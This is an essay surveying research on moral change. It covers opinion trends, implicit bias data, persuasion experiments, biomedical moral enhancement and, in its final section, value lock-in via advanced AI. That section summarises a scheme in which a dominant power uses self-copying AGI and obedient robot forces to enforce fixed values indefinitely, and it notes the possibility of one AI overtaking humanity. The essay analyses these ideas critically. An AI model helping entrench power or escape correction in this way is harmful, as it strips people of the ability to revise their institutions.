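Most of these theories depend on some claim about how people change, for example that stories widen sympathy or that fear narrows it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested many such claims, using surveys that repeat the same questions for decades and experiments on voters' doorsteps. Researchers almost always infer moral sentiments from what people say, how fast they press a key or how they divide a small sum of money. So when a survey finds that fewer people condemn homosexuality than before, people's feelings may have changed, or they may be applying the same feelings differently.

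### Opinions that gain ground

American opinion on many moral issues has become more liberal over the past half-century, but much faster on some than on others. The Swedish researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues attribute the difference to the arguments available to each side, which they compared with 44 years of American polls. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that they studied 74 issues and found that a position gains support faster the more closely it is connected with fairness and harm. Support for same-sex marriage rose quickly because the arguments for it appeal to fairness, while those against it appeal to authority and purity. Euthanasia has powerful arguments on both sides, so opinion about it has changed slowly.

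In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) explain that they measure these connections by asking people for their position on an issue, such as whether they favour the death penalty, and showing them a list of general arguments, such as that someone acts unfairly. People tick the arguments that justify their own position and those they would expect an opponent to use. A position's argument advantage is the share of people who connect it with arguments about harm, fairness or liberty, minus the share who connect the opposite position with them. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about these connections. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found a correlation of 0.92 between scores based on liberals' answers and scores based on conservatives'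 answers.

The theory assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. Suppose there are 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and half of each group accept same-sex marriage. Everyone hears one argument from someone chosen at random, so in each group 25 opponents hear an argument for acceptance and 25 supporters hear one against it. An argument of a kind that matters to the listener has a 20% chance of changing their mind. Both kinds matter to conservatives, so five switch each way and 50 still accept same-sex marriage. Among liberals, the arguments against acceptance have only an 8% chance of succeeding, so five people switch to acceptance and two switch away, leaving 53 who accept it. Supporters now outnumber opponents overall, so in the next round conservatives hear slightly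 more arguments for acceptance than against it and begin to move toward acceptance too.

The theory fits the data fairly well. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support for 35 moral policies. Strimling and colleagues tested how well surveys up to 2010 could have predicted American opinion on 63 issues in 2018. The typical error was 6.7 percentage points if they assumed no change, 5.3 if they extended past trends and 4.5 if they used argument advantage. They also published predictions before the next survey came out and got the direction of change right in two-thirds of cases.

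*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantage again predicted the direction of change, and its effect was stronger in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. The estimates for single countries are noisy because some countries had only two surveys to compare.

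All this is consistent with people keeping the same moral sentiments but applying them differently. People who came to accept same-sex marriage may have always cared about fairness and come to see that it covered gay couples, much as Hume's contemporaries changed their minds about luxury without caring any less about society. This account would also explain why opinion has moved in similar directions in very different countries.

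But the theory assumes this stability without establishing it. The model treats the arguments as fixed, and Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether they stay the same over time. The model also doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Conservatives in the model change their minds only because they meet more people on one side, so their new opinion need not reflect a better understanding of the issue.

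The evidence about individuals is thinner. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Luttrell and Togans (2021) point out that people resist persuasion and group pressure more when they regard their attitude as a moral one. The theory can allow for this because it requires people to change their minds only occasionally over several decades.

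### What people report and how they react

The website Project Implicit measures feelings about groups such as gay people more directly than questions about marriage law do. Volunteers rate which of two groups they prefer on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference. They also take the Implicit Association Test, in which they sort pictures and words as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when thin people share a key with words like "joyful" than when fat people do gets a positive score, which researchers take as a sign of an automatic preference for thin people.

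Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took between 2007 and 2020. Stated preferences weakened on all six topics, by between 22% for age and 98% for race. Automatic preferences fell by 65% for sexuality and by about a quarter for race and skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight. Charlesworth and Banaji weighted the results so that changes in who took the tests would not drive the trends.

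Other countries show a similar split. *International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* covers 1.4 million people in 33 countries from 2009 to 2019. Stated bias fell on all five topics, but automatic bias fell only for sexuality, by 36%. It stayed level for race, age and body weight, and rose by 20% for skin tone. In the University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025), the psychologist Benedek Kurdi says the likely causes of the change on sexuality include social movements, people coming out and more varied portrayals of gay people in the media.

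Researchers expected these declines to continue. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) tested that forecast with 2.5 million more Americans from 2021 to 2024, and found that bias had risen on every topic. The table gives the average scores for the six older topics. A positive score means a preference for the group that society usually favours, such as straight, white or thin people.

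| | Automatic: 2007 | 2021 | 2024 | Stated: 2007 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Skin tone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Disability | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Body weight | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

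The paper's percentages make the rises look larger than they are. Stated racial bias, for instance, rose by 79%, but only from −0.04 to −0.01, or from a very slight preference for Black people to almost none. Most of the change since 2007 on sexuality and race remained at the end of 2024.

Some groups changed more sharply than the average. Conservatives' stated preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11 in four years, while liberals moved slightly further the other way. Young respondents, who had changed fastest before 2020, now showed larger increases than older ones on most topics.

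Automatic bias began to rise around the middle of 2020, and stated bias on most topics began to rise about a year later. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that political hostility, economic insecurity and the pandemic may have contributed. Buchanan and Powell's view that threats narrow moral concern would predict something like this, but too much happened at once for these data to show which causes mattered. A single event can also change bias briefly. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 triggered rapid but fleeting decline* reports that automatic racial bias dropped sharply when the protests began, then slowly returned to its earlier level as attention faded.

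Researchers disagree about whether the automatic test measures feelings at all. Replication Index's *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026) argues that scores have only weak relations with behaviour, and that the race test may partly measure associations with the colours black and white. Charlesworth and Banaji answer that most such criticisms apply to individual scores and matter less for averages over many people. They are right about random errors, but averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Still, a constant association with colours could not make scores fall for fourteen years, so the trend may be more trustworthy than the level. The test might be measuring people's knowledge of their culture. If television starts showing gay couples as happy and ordinary, a viewer may connect them with good words more quickly, whatever he feels about them.

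On age, disability and weight, Americans became more likely to say they had no preference, while their automatic reactions stayed much the same. This fits Hume's remark that people may correct their language when their sentiments are too stubborn. On sexuality, both stated and automatic bias fell by more than half, which is hard to explain as politeness. Before 2020, people's attitudes also shifted within each generation, so the change did not come only from young people replacing old ones. Some feelings towards a group can probably change within about fifteen years.

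### Deliberate attempts

These trends do not show whether anyone can cause such a change on purpose. In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a famous study that claimed a short conversation could increase voters' support for same-sex marriage, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found serious irregularities in its data. Broockman and Kalla then reported a real experiment of this kind in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016).

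In South Florida, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters at their doors. Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned voters to either a roughly ten-minute conversation about transgender people or a conversation about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with what transgender people go through. These voters became warmer towards transgender people and remained so three months later. The change was larger than the average fall in Americans' hostility to gay people between 1998 and 2012.

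The follow-ups found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) describes three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, conversations that used arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, exclusionary attitudes weakened by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. An effect of that size would move a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

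This supports Rorty's belief in stories over arguments, though it suggests that a single story is unlikely to do much. It is also hard to reconcile with Strimling's theory, which relies on arguments to change minds. The evidence and the theory could both be right if one argument at the door has no measurable effect but hundreds of arguments from friends and newspapers eventually do. Alternatively, people who tick "fairness" on a list may be choosing a respectable justification for something they already felt because they knew gay people.

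Other attempts have mostly done no better. *Prejudice Reduction* (Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. About three-quarters of them tested brief, inexpensive interventions whose long-term effects remain unclear. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished, and the most rigorous experiments often found limited effects. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Calvin Lai and colleagues, 2016) tested nine interventions on 6,321 people. All nine immediately reduced automatic racial preferences, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

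Such failures do not show that feelings are fixed. A sentimentalist who follows Hume would not expect an exercise lasting a few minutes to undo years of custom. In the long-run data, people's reactions to gay people appear to have changed a great deal while families, workplaces, laws and television were all changing at once. Experimenters cannot randomly assign countries to undergo such changes, which makes the most powerful influences on feeling the hardest to test.

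### How far concern extends

People also differ in how widely they care. Adam Waytz and colleagues reported seven studies of this in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019). In one task, Americans divided 100 units of moral concern among sixteen categories, from their immediate family to everything that exists. Liberals tended to spread their concern more widely than conservatives, who tended to concentrate it on those closer to them. In another task, participants marked how far outwards their concern reached, with everything nearer included. A diagram of these marks later circulated online as proof that liberals care more about strangers than about their own families, but a mark near the edge did not mean that a participant cared less about family. Because the studies compare different people at one time, they cannot show whether anyone's moral concern is widening.

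Concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Respondents would presumably have judged 200,000 deaths to be worse than 2,000, but the feeling behind their answers seems to have been a response to the image of a bird covered in oil rather than to the number of deaths.

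There is weaker evidence that people give more to help a single named victim. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to help one named girl in Mali as after reading statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the first experiment with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no such difference. Large numbers may leave people unmoved, but it is doubtful that naming a single victim reliably makes them give more.

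The bias towards one's own group has better support. *Ingroup favoritism in cooperation* (Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 experimental results and found that people cooperate somewhat more with members of their own group, by about 0.32 standard deviations. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations* (2021), Angelo Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country or abroad. People favoured compatriots to a similar degree across these countries, which differed widely in wealth, disease and the strength of their laws.

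That consistency counts against the view that safety and good institutions dissolve people's preference for their own group. But the games have small stakes, and giving a compatriot a little more is very different from wishing a foreigner harm. A country could abolish slavery, admit refugees and pay for vaccines abroad while its citizens still favoured one another in such a game. In *Agency in Progress*, Bina (2023) rejects the view that evolution has rigidly bound people to a narrow concern, and argues that socialisation and other favourable conditions can produce considerable psychological change. The experiments are compatible with this if the change only has to make group preference less important, not abolish it.

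### The belief that people are getting worse

People's impressions of moral change are unreliable. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, found that people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and that surveys have recorded this belief for at least 70 years. Respondents attributed the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to each generation being less moral than the last. But when surveys asked about the current behavior of people around them, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades.

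Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest two causes of the illusion. People hear mostly bad things about strangers, and bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, so the present looks grim and the past looks better than it was. If this is right, the illusion should weaken when people think about those they know well, or about times before they were born. Their further studies confirmed both predictions.

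Their comparison may be flawed, because people in 1970 and in 2010 could each have rated their neighbours by the expectations of their own time. If so, the ratings could stay level while conduct improved or worsened. Questions about particular events, such as being treated with respect, are less open to this objection, but ideas of respect change too. Counting what people do avoids this problem. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined 511 studies of cooperation games from 1956 to 2017 and found a slight increase in cooperation.

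So a widespread sense that people are getting worse is poor evidence that they are, though this doesn't show that they are getting better. These surveys mostly concern everyday honesty and kindness, and a society could stay the same in those respects while changing how it treats prisoners, foreigners or animals. People who feel sure that they live in an age of moral progress also rely on selected news and their own memories, and should be equally ready to check that belief.

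### From change to improvement

The evidence is strongest for opinions, which clearly change, often in a predictable direction. There is also reasonable evidence that feelings towards particular groups can change, at least towards groups defined by sexuality. It is much less clear whether the underlying concerns for harm and fairness have changed, because research on opinion mostly takes them for granted. Even if the same arguments persuade people in 94 societies today, they might not have persuaded people in 1700.

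Calling any of these changes an improvement requires a theory of progress. According to Bina, such a theory needs a standard for judging changes, a theory of value that justifies the standard, reliable ways to assess whether a change meets it, and an explanation of how morals change. Surveys and experiments help a great deal with assessing and explaining changes, but they cannot supply the standard or the theory of value behind it. Bina's own proposal, that progress consists in people gaining agency and autonomy or exercising them better, cannot be derived from the data.

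This step is easy to miss because researchers often describe the changes in words that already imply improvement. Project Implicit's researchers call movement towards zero a fall in bias, which few readers would consider a neutral description. Zero is a sensible target for black and white people, or gay and straight people, because we already think that these differences do not justify a preference. But we don't think people should be neutral between bullies and their victims. A test that paired those groups might find a strong and stable preference for the victims, and a fall towards zero would be alarming.

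Argument advantage does not settle the matter either, because it measures whether people connect a position with harm or fairness, not whether they are right to do so. If a campaign convinced parents that gay teachers endanger children, intolerance would gain an argument from harm, and the same surveys would record any resulting rise in intolerance.

A sentimentalist who already has a standard can still use the data to judge whether a particular change meets it. Suppose she counts a change of feeling as an improvement when it comes from learning what other people's lives are like. The conversations in Florida are then a promising case, since voters were asked to think about what transgender people go through. The rise in bias after 2020 would count against progress if false rumours caused it, but researchers have not yet established the cause.

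## Changing moral feelings by biomedical means

Conversations and short exercises mostly change people's feelings only slightly or temporarily. This fits Hume's view that people can change their circumstances but not their nature. Since 2008 several philosophers have proposed changing that nature directly, with drugs, brain stimulation or genetic modification, which they call moral enhancement. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* traces the idea to a paper by Thomas Douglas. Critics of other enhancements often object that someone who takes a drug to improve his memory may cheat or harm his competitors. Douglas argued that a drug that made him more moral would presumably lead him to treat them better.

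### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the case for moral enhancement as a matter of urgency, also in 2008. They restated their argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) and defended it again in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. For most of their history, human beings lived in small groups, with tools that could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future.
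2. Their moral psychology adapted to those conditions. People care most about relatives and associates, about the near future and about sufferers they can see, and very little about strangers.
3. Modern technology lets people do harm all over the world and far into the future.
4. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good, so a few badly motivated people can outweigh many good ones.
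5. Moral teaching has not strengthened people's concern enough to match their new powers, and it probably won't do so in time.
6. We should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and use them alongside education and better institutions.

The philosopher John Harris called step 4 "manifestly absurd" and gave vaccines as an example of a great and lasting benefit. Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but may never have the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization needed ten years and had to reach every country to eradicate it, whereas colonial settlers had spread it just by handing out infected blankets.

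They are probably right, but this also makes their proposal harder to carry out. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if he could. In a world of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. A treatment that reformed 99% of them would leave 80, and they would be the least likely to accept it. Buchanan and Powell similarly doubt that terrorist organisations would take pills to increase their empathy. The argument is stronger for climate change and global poverty, where a moderate increase in most people's concern could change how they vote, even if some people did not change at all.

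### Harris on freedom

In *Moral enhancement and freedom* (2011), Harris argued that attempts to enhance particular moral emotions were unlikely to succeed, and that enhancing people's general ability to think was more promising. He also thought such attempts threatened freedom. We often know what is good and fail to do it, and Harris described the space between knowing and doing as "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". He thought we would lose that freedom if a drug made it impossible to do wrong.

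Persson and Savulescu answer that biomedical treatment would leave people free on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that causes them to do what they think good more often takes away none of their freedom, since they still act for reasons, as virtuous people already do. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can be completely effective, so they remain free.

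The reply is convincing on the first possibility, since an honest shopkeeper who could never bring herself to cheat a customer is no less free than one who struggles with the temptation. On the second, it shows only that some freedom would remain. If a treatment cut a man's chance of giving in to temptation from 40% to 5%, he could still give in or resist, but Harris could say that the man had less room to choose. Neither answer deals with a government that puts the drug in the water supply. People who object to that don't want someone else to choose their character, however well they behave afterwards.

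Harris also argued that education and clearer thinking could defeat racism without any biological intervention. Persson and Savulescu agree that racism often rests on false beliefs, but they think people can give up the beliefs and keep the hostility. This fits the surveys in which Americans' stated preferences changed more than their automatic reactions, though those surveys do not show that a drug would work better.

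Their own evidence for a biological basis is weaker in places. They report that women on average have more empathy than men, and they suggest making men "more like the men who are more like women" in empathy and aggression. They take the difference between the sexes as good evidence of a biological cause. But parents and schools also treat girls and boys differently, so we cannot infer from the difference alone how much biology contributes.

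### Whether institutions are enough

Buchanan and Powell reply to Persson and Savulescu, as they do to those who think evolution limits moral inclusion, that an evolved trait need not be fixed. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* makes the related point that whether a disposition is undesirable and how we could change it matter for moral purposes, but where it came from does not.

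Buchanan and Powell also think the historical record favours institutions. Courts, markets and the rule of law have already reduced violence and encouraged cooperation, whereas nobody has yet solved a serious social problem by enhancing people's moral feelings. Developed democracies almost never fight one another, although researchers disagree about why. Even a perfect drug would need vast new institutions to distribute it and make sure people took it. Buchanan and Powell argue that anyone who thinks culture is too weak to solve our problems can't rely on it to organise this work.

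Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that people can be too weak to do the right thing when the time comes but still strong enough to prepare for it. In a calm moment, someone may believe she ought to fly less but know that she will give in when a cheap ticket appears. If a safe treatment would strengthen her resolve, she might take it beforehand. Hume's case for government relied on the same kind of foresight.

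Persson and Savulescu's better reply is that Buchanan and Powell's theory explains why people turn against outsiders in an epidemic or a war, but not why parents favour their own children even in the safest and richest societies. They point out that nepotism is common in palaces, because the highest positions are scarce however wealthy a society becomes. They doubt that argument or social pressure could ever make parents impartial between their own children and others.

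Buchanan and Powell concede that threats do not explain favouritism towards relatives, but reply that people can still come to see nepotism as wrong, and that governments and firms have rules against it, some of which work well. Hume thought magistrates changed people's conduct without changing their nature, and these rules do the same. For example, a judge may have to withdraw from her son's trial even though she loves him as much as before.

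Rules are not enough on their own, because people have to want them. Persson and Savulescu argue that in a democracy, voters who care little about poor foreigners are unlikely to elect politicians who would make them pay to help. Few rich countries meet even the United Nations' target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Still, the two sides now differ less than their language suggests. Persson and Savulescu present biomedical treatment as one means among several and say that it may never work, while Buchanan and Powell don't object to it in principle. They disagree about how much to expect from research that has hardly begun.

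### What serotonin and oxytocin do

People in this debate usually cite experiments with existing substances. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin in the brain, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. The volunteers considered dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. On citalopram they were more likely to call the killing forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing.

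Neither change is clearly an improvement. Someone who thinks we should save the greatest number will say the drug made the volunteers' judgement worse. Accepting an unfair offer may show mercy towards the other player or a failure to stand up for fairness. Harris and Sarah Chan called serotonin a moral "de-enhancer". They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on a passenger plane, would have acted if he had been more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the volunteers were judging imaginary harm to innocent people. The other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to attack a terrorist.

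Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, moved from imaginary dilemmas to decisions about inflicting pain for money. Citalopram again made people more averse to causing harm, whether to another person or to themselves. That suggests a general caution about bad outcomes rather than a stronger moral feeling. It also fits the hypothesis in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. This follow-up gives the basic finding some support, but it had the same lead researcher, and the effect may have little to do with concern for others.

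The standard reference on oxytocin, a hormone involved in reproduction and social bonding, is a set of double-blind experiments that Carsten De Dreu and colleagues published in 2011. Dutch men inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo. Those who took oxytocin favoured their own group more, both in the emotions they attributed to people and in their choices in moral dilemmas. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* summarises the effect as mainly stronger favouritism towards the in-group, with less sign of hostility to others. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* describes the same pattern in how much Dutch participants said they liked Dutch people and Germans.

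Experiments with money have had similar results, at least when groups compete. The review *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology* of group loyalty describes three in which oxytocin increased trust and generosity within the group but did not increase distrust or hatred of the other group. The effect may still harm outsiders. In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012), men played a conflict game in which a rival group's decisions could cost them or their companions money. Oxytocin could make them refuse to cooperate with the rivals in order to protect companions who were at risk.

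Other results point in the opposite direction. One experiment found that oxytocin increased empathy for the pain of people in an out-group, and another found that it increased cooperation with both the in-group and the out-group when the two were not competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* links the body's own oxytocin to less favouritism. The effect seems to depend heavily on the situation, so it would be wrong to call oxytocin a general moral enhancer or a drug that increases prejudice.

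Buchanan and Powell argue from the evidence of favouritism that altruism and partiality may have the same biological causes, so that strengthening one would strengthen the other. Persson and Savulescu answer that even if altruism evolved through conflict between groups, it may persist without it, and that people can extend it by deliberately imagining what strangers feel. But they do not expect treatment and reasoning together to make us care as much about strangers as about those close to us. They also see no biomedical way yet to spread concern more evenly, as opposed to strengthening it.

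### A treatment that removes partiality

Suppose such a treatment existed. A mother has enough painkiller to spare either her son 4 hours of pain or two children she has never met 3 hours each. If she cares ten times as much about her son's pain as about a stranger's, she gives helping him a weight of 4 × 10 = 40 and helping the strangers a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. After the treatment, she cares equally about every child's pain, so the weights become 4 and 6, and she gives the painkiller to the strangers.

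Her moral sentiments change along with her affections. Before the treatment, when she thought calmly about mothers she had never met, she approved of those who put their own children first. She would have been appalled by a woman who let her son suffer to help strangers. Afterwards she approves of that woman and regards her own earlier choice as a kind of nepotism. If she would disapprove of either set of feelings while she had the other, which set should we use to judge the treatment?

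The treatment is a corruption by a rigid standard tied to the feelings people have now. But if everyone took it, they could tie a rigid standard to their new feelings, and the treatment would be a great advance by that standard.

A moving standard is even less helpful. It implies that favouring one's own child was right before the treatment and wrong afterwards, and that nothing has improved or declined. It also could not rank two treatments if the people who took each approved of the result. One treatment might make the mother impartial by lowering her concern for her son from 10 to 1, and another by raising her concern for every other child from 1 to 10. The second gives 40 for her son and 60 for the strangers, so she makes the same choice about the painkiller under both treatments. But the first leaves her nearly indifferent to all children, while the second makes her grieve for each of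 them as her own.

The treated mother's approval is poor evidence that impartiality is better, because the treatment would produce it either way. If she had changed her mind after working in a children's hospital, she could describe what she had seen, and her earlier self could have weighed it. A drug that only resets her feelings gives her nothing to describe. Her earlier disapproval is not decisive either, since it may just be the bias that the treatment removes.

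In step-by-step improvement, we consider whether the mother has a reason for each part of the change that she can appreciate beforehand, so we need not choose one of these judges in advance. She already believes that other children's pain is as bad for them as her son's is for him, so she has reason to welcome a treatment that helps her keep this in mind. If she is a teacher who thinks examiners should be fair, she may also want help marking her son's work fairly. Persson and Savulescu defend a change of this kind when they say enhancement should weaken family ties only where those ties produce unjust favouritism.

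She has much less reason to stop loving her son more than other children. He wants a parent to whom he matters especially, and from Hume's general point of view, what he would lose counts in judging her character. She can also say that she wants every child to have someone who puts that child first, a reason that doesn't depend on his being hers. A critic could answer that some children have nobody and that her partiality does nothing for them. This is a good reason for her to pay for their care, and perhaps to give up some of her son's comforts, but not yet a reason to stop caring about him more than about them.

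Taking the treatment in small doses would not settle the matter. Suppose at a weight of 10 she thinks 8 would be slightly better, at 8 she prefers 6, and so on down to 1. She approves of each dose when she takes it, but at the start she would have rejected the final result. If the later approvals come only from the earlier doses, they are no better as evidence than her approval of a single large dose. She therefore needs to check both the steps and the final result against concerns the drug has not altered.

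A reversible treatment would make it easier to tell whether parents who lost their partiality had learned something or only come to feel differently. If treated parents wanted to stay treated and those who went back were glad to be back, each group might only be expressing its current feelings. But if most parents who had recovered their partiality, and remembered life without it, asked to give it up again, that would be better evidence that they had learned something. The evidence would still be open to doubt, because their memories might mislead them or the drug might have lasting effects.

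Persson and Savulescu partly avoid the conflict by defining moral enhancement as strengthening people's motivation to do what they already think just and beneficial, so that the treated person acts on her own standard. But a slaveholder who sincerely thought it just to return escaped slaves would do so more reliably after treatment. People have to correct their judgements as well as strengthen their motives, and those who choose the treatment will have the faults it is meant to cure. Persson and Savulescu call this a "boot-strapping problem" and admit that they cannot fully solve it. They hope that each successful step would make the next one more likely. That depends on people still being able to recognise mistakes, which is a strong reason not to begin with an irreversible treatment.

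## Locking in present values through future technologies

The effects of a drug that changes moral feelings wear off, and parents don't pass them on to their children. Some philosophers think that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for much longer, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised this fear of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and revised the argument in "Better Futures" (2025), an essay series for the research organisation Forethought. Nobody has shown that any existing technology locks in values. But recent research has found that talking to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift people's moral judgements, and there is early evidence that people and models may narrow each other's ideas.

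### How values might become permanent

In his book, MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can work into many shapes until it cools. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review of the book on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) called three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is fairly plastic at present, that people can shape future values, and that plasticity tends to come early and rigidity later.

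Later rigidity is the hardest of these to believe in, because values have never stopped changing. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that past change doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles. In his view, people have failed to control the future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that faithfully carry out their wishes after death. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals have also upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles within years or decades.

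"AGI and Lock-In", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. According to MacAskill's summary, a dominant world power that wanted to keep a constitution in force indefinitely could do the following:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
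2. Put the AGI in charge of the country, or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As later AGIs learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goal.

Each generation of judges can reinterpret a written constitution. MacAskill compares step 4 to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what they meant. The ghosts would still have to rule on things they had never imagined, so fixing their goals would not settle every decision in advance, but all the decisions would stay within their outlook. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way.

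Finnveden and his co-authors define global value lock-in as a change after which powerful actors, who might previously have come to adopt any of many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. By this definition, rulers have locked in their values even if they could change their minds, as long as they never will. They can also lock in a procedure for change, such as a rule about who may amend the constitution and how.

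MacAskill describes other ways that technology could lock in present values. Digital minds would not age, and a dictator like Stalin could fill the government and army with copies of himself. People might alter their own minds. A zealot, for example, could choose to become unable to doubt his religion. People might also design the minds of later generations. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way, and that it could lose this source of change if each generation designed the next to share its views.

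Some routes to lock-in remove sources of disruption. Once people had invented everything they ever would, no new invention could unseat those in power. A single world power would have no rivals, and if distant star systems were easy to defend, whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore says people should keep their options open on who controls resources in space.

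A lock-in could also begin with a government that is secure for only a short time. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only about 35%. If the risk of failure instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% and so on, the chance would be about 81%. So the argument requires the chance of success to rise with each period.

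### Doubts about lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not die, but programmers keep altering it and it decays. Immortal beings might also compete without any of them taking over the world. Hanson thought the only serious route to a takeover that MacAskill offered was one AI system rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity combined, and he considered that unlikely.

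The first of these points is weaker against Finnveden and his co-authors than against the book. A firm drifts partly because new people run it and nobody can consult an exact copy of its founder, whereas the AGI in their scheme has such a copy. But the scheme makes the large assumption that engineers can give an AGI a precise goal and later verify that the AGI still has that goal. Hanson's doubt about a takeover still applies to MacAskill's newer essay, which relies on an "intelligence explosion" that could turn a country's small lead into a decisive one.

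Others who take lock-in seriously admit that the case is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century, wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his main treatment of the subject was "pretty hand-wavy". A reader commenting on another of Schliesser's posts agreed that bad political systems can be stable, but did not accept that stability for the foreseeable future means stability forever. However, lock-in could be terrible without lasting forever, as it would have been if eighteenth-century governments had been able to preserve slavery for another thousand years.

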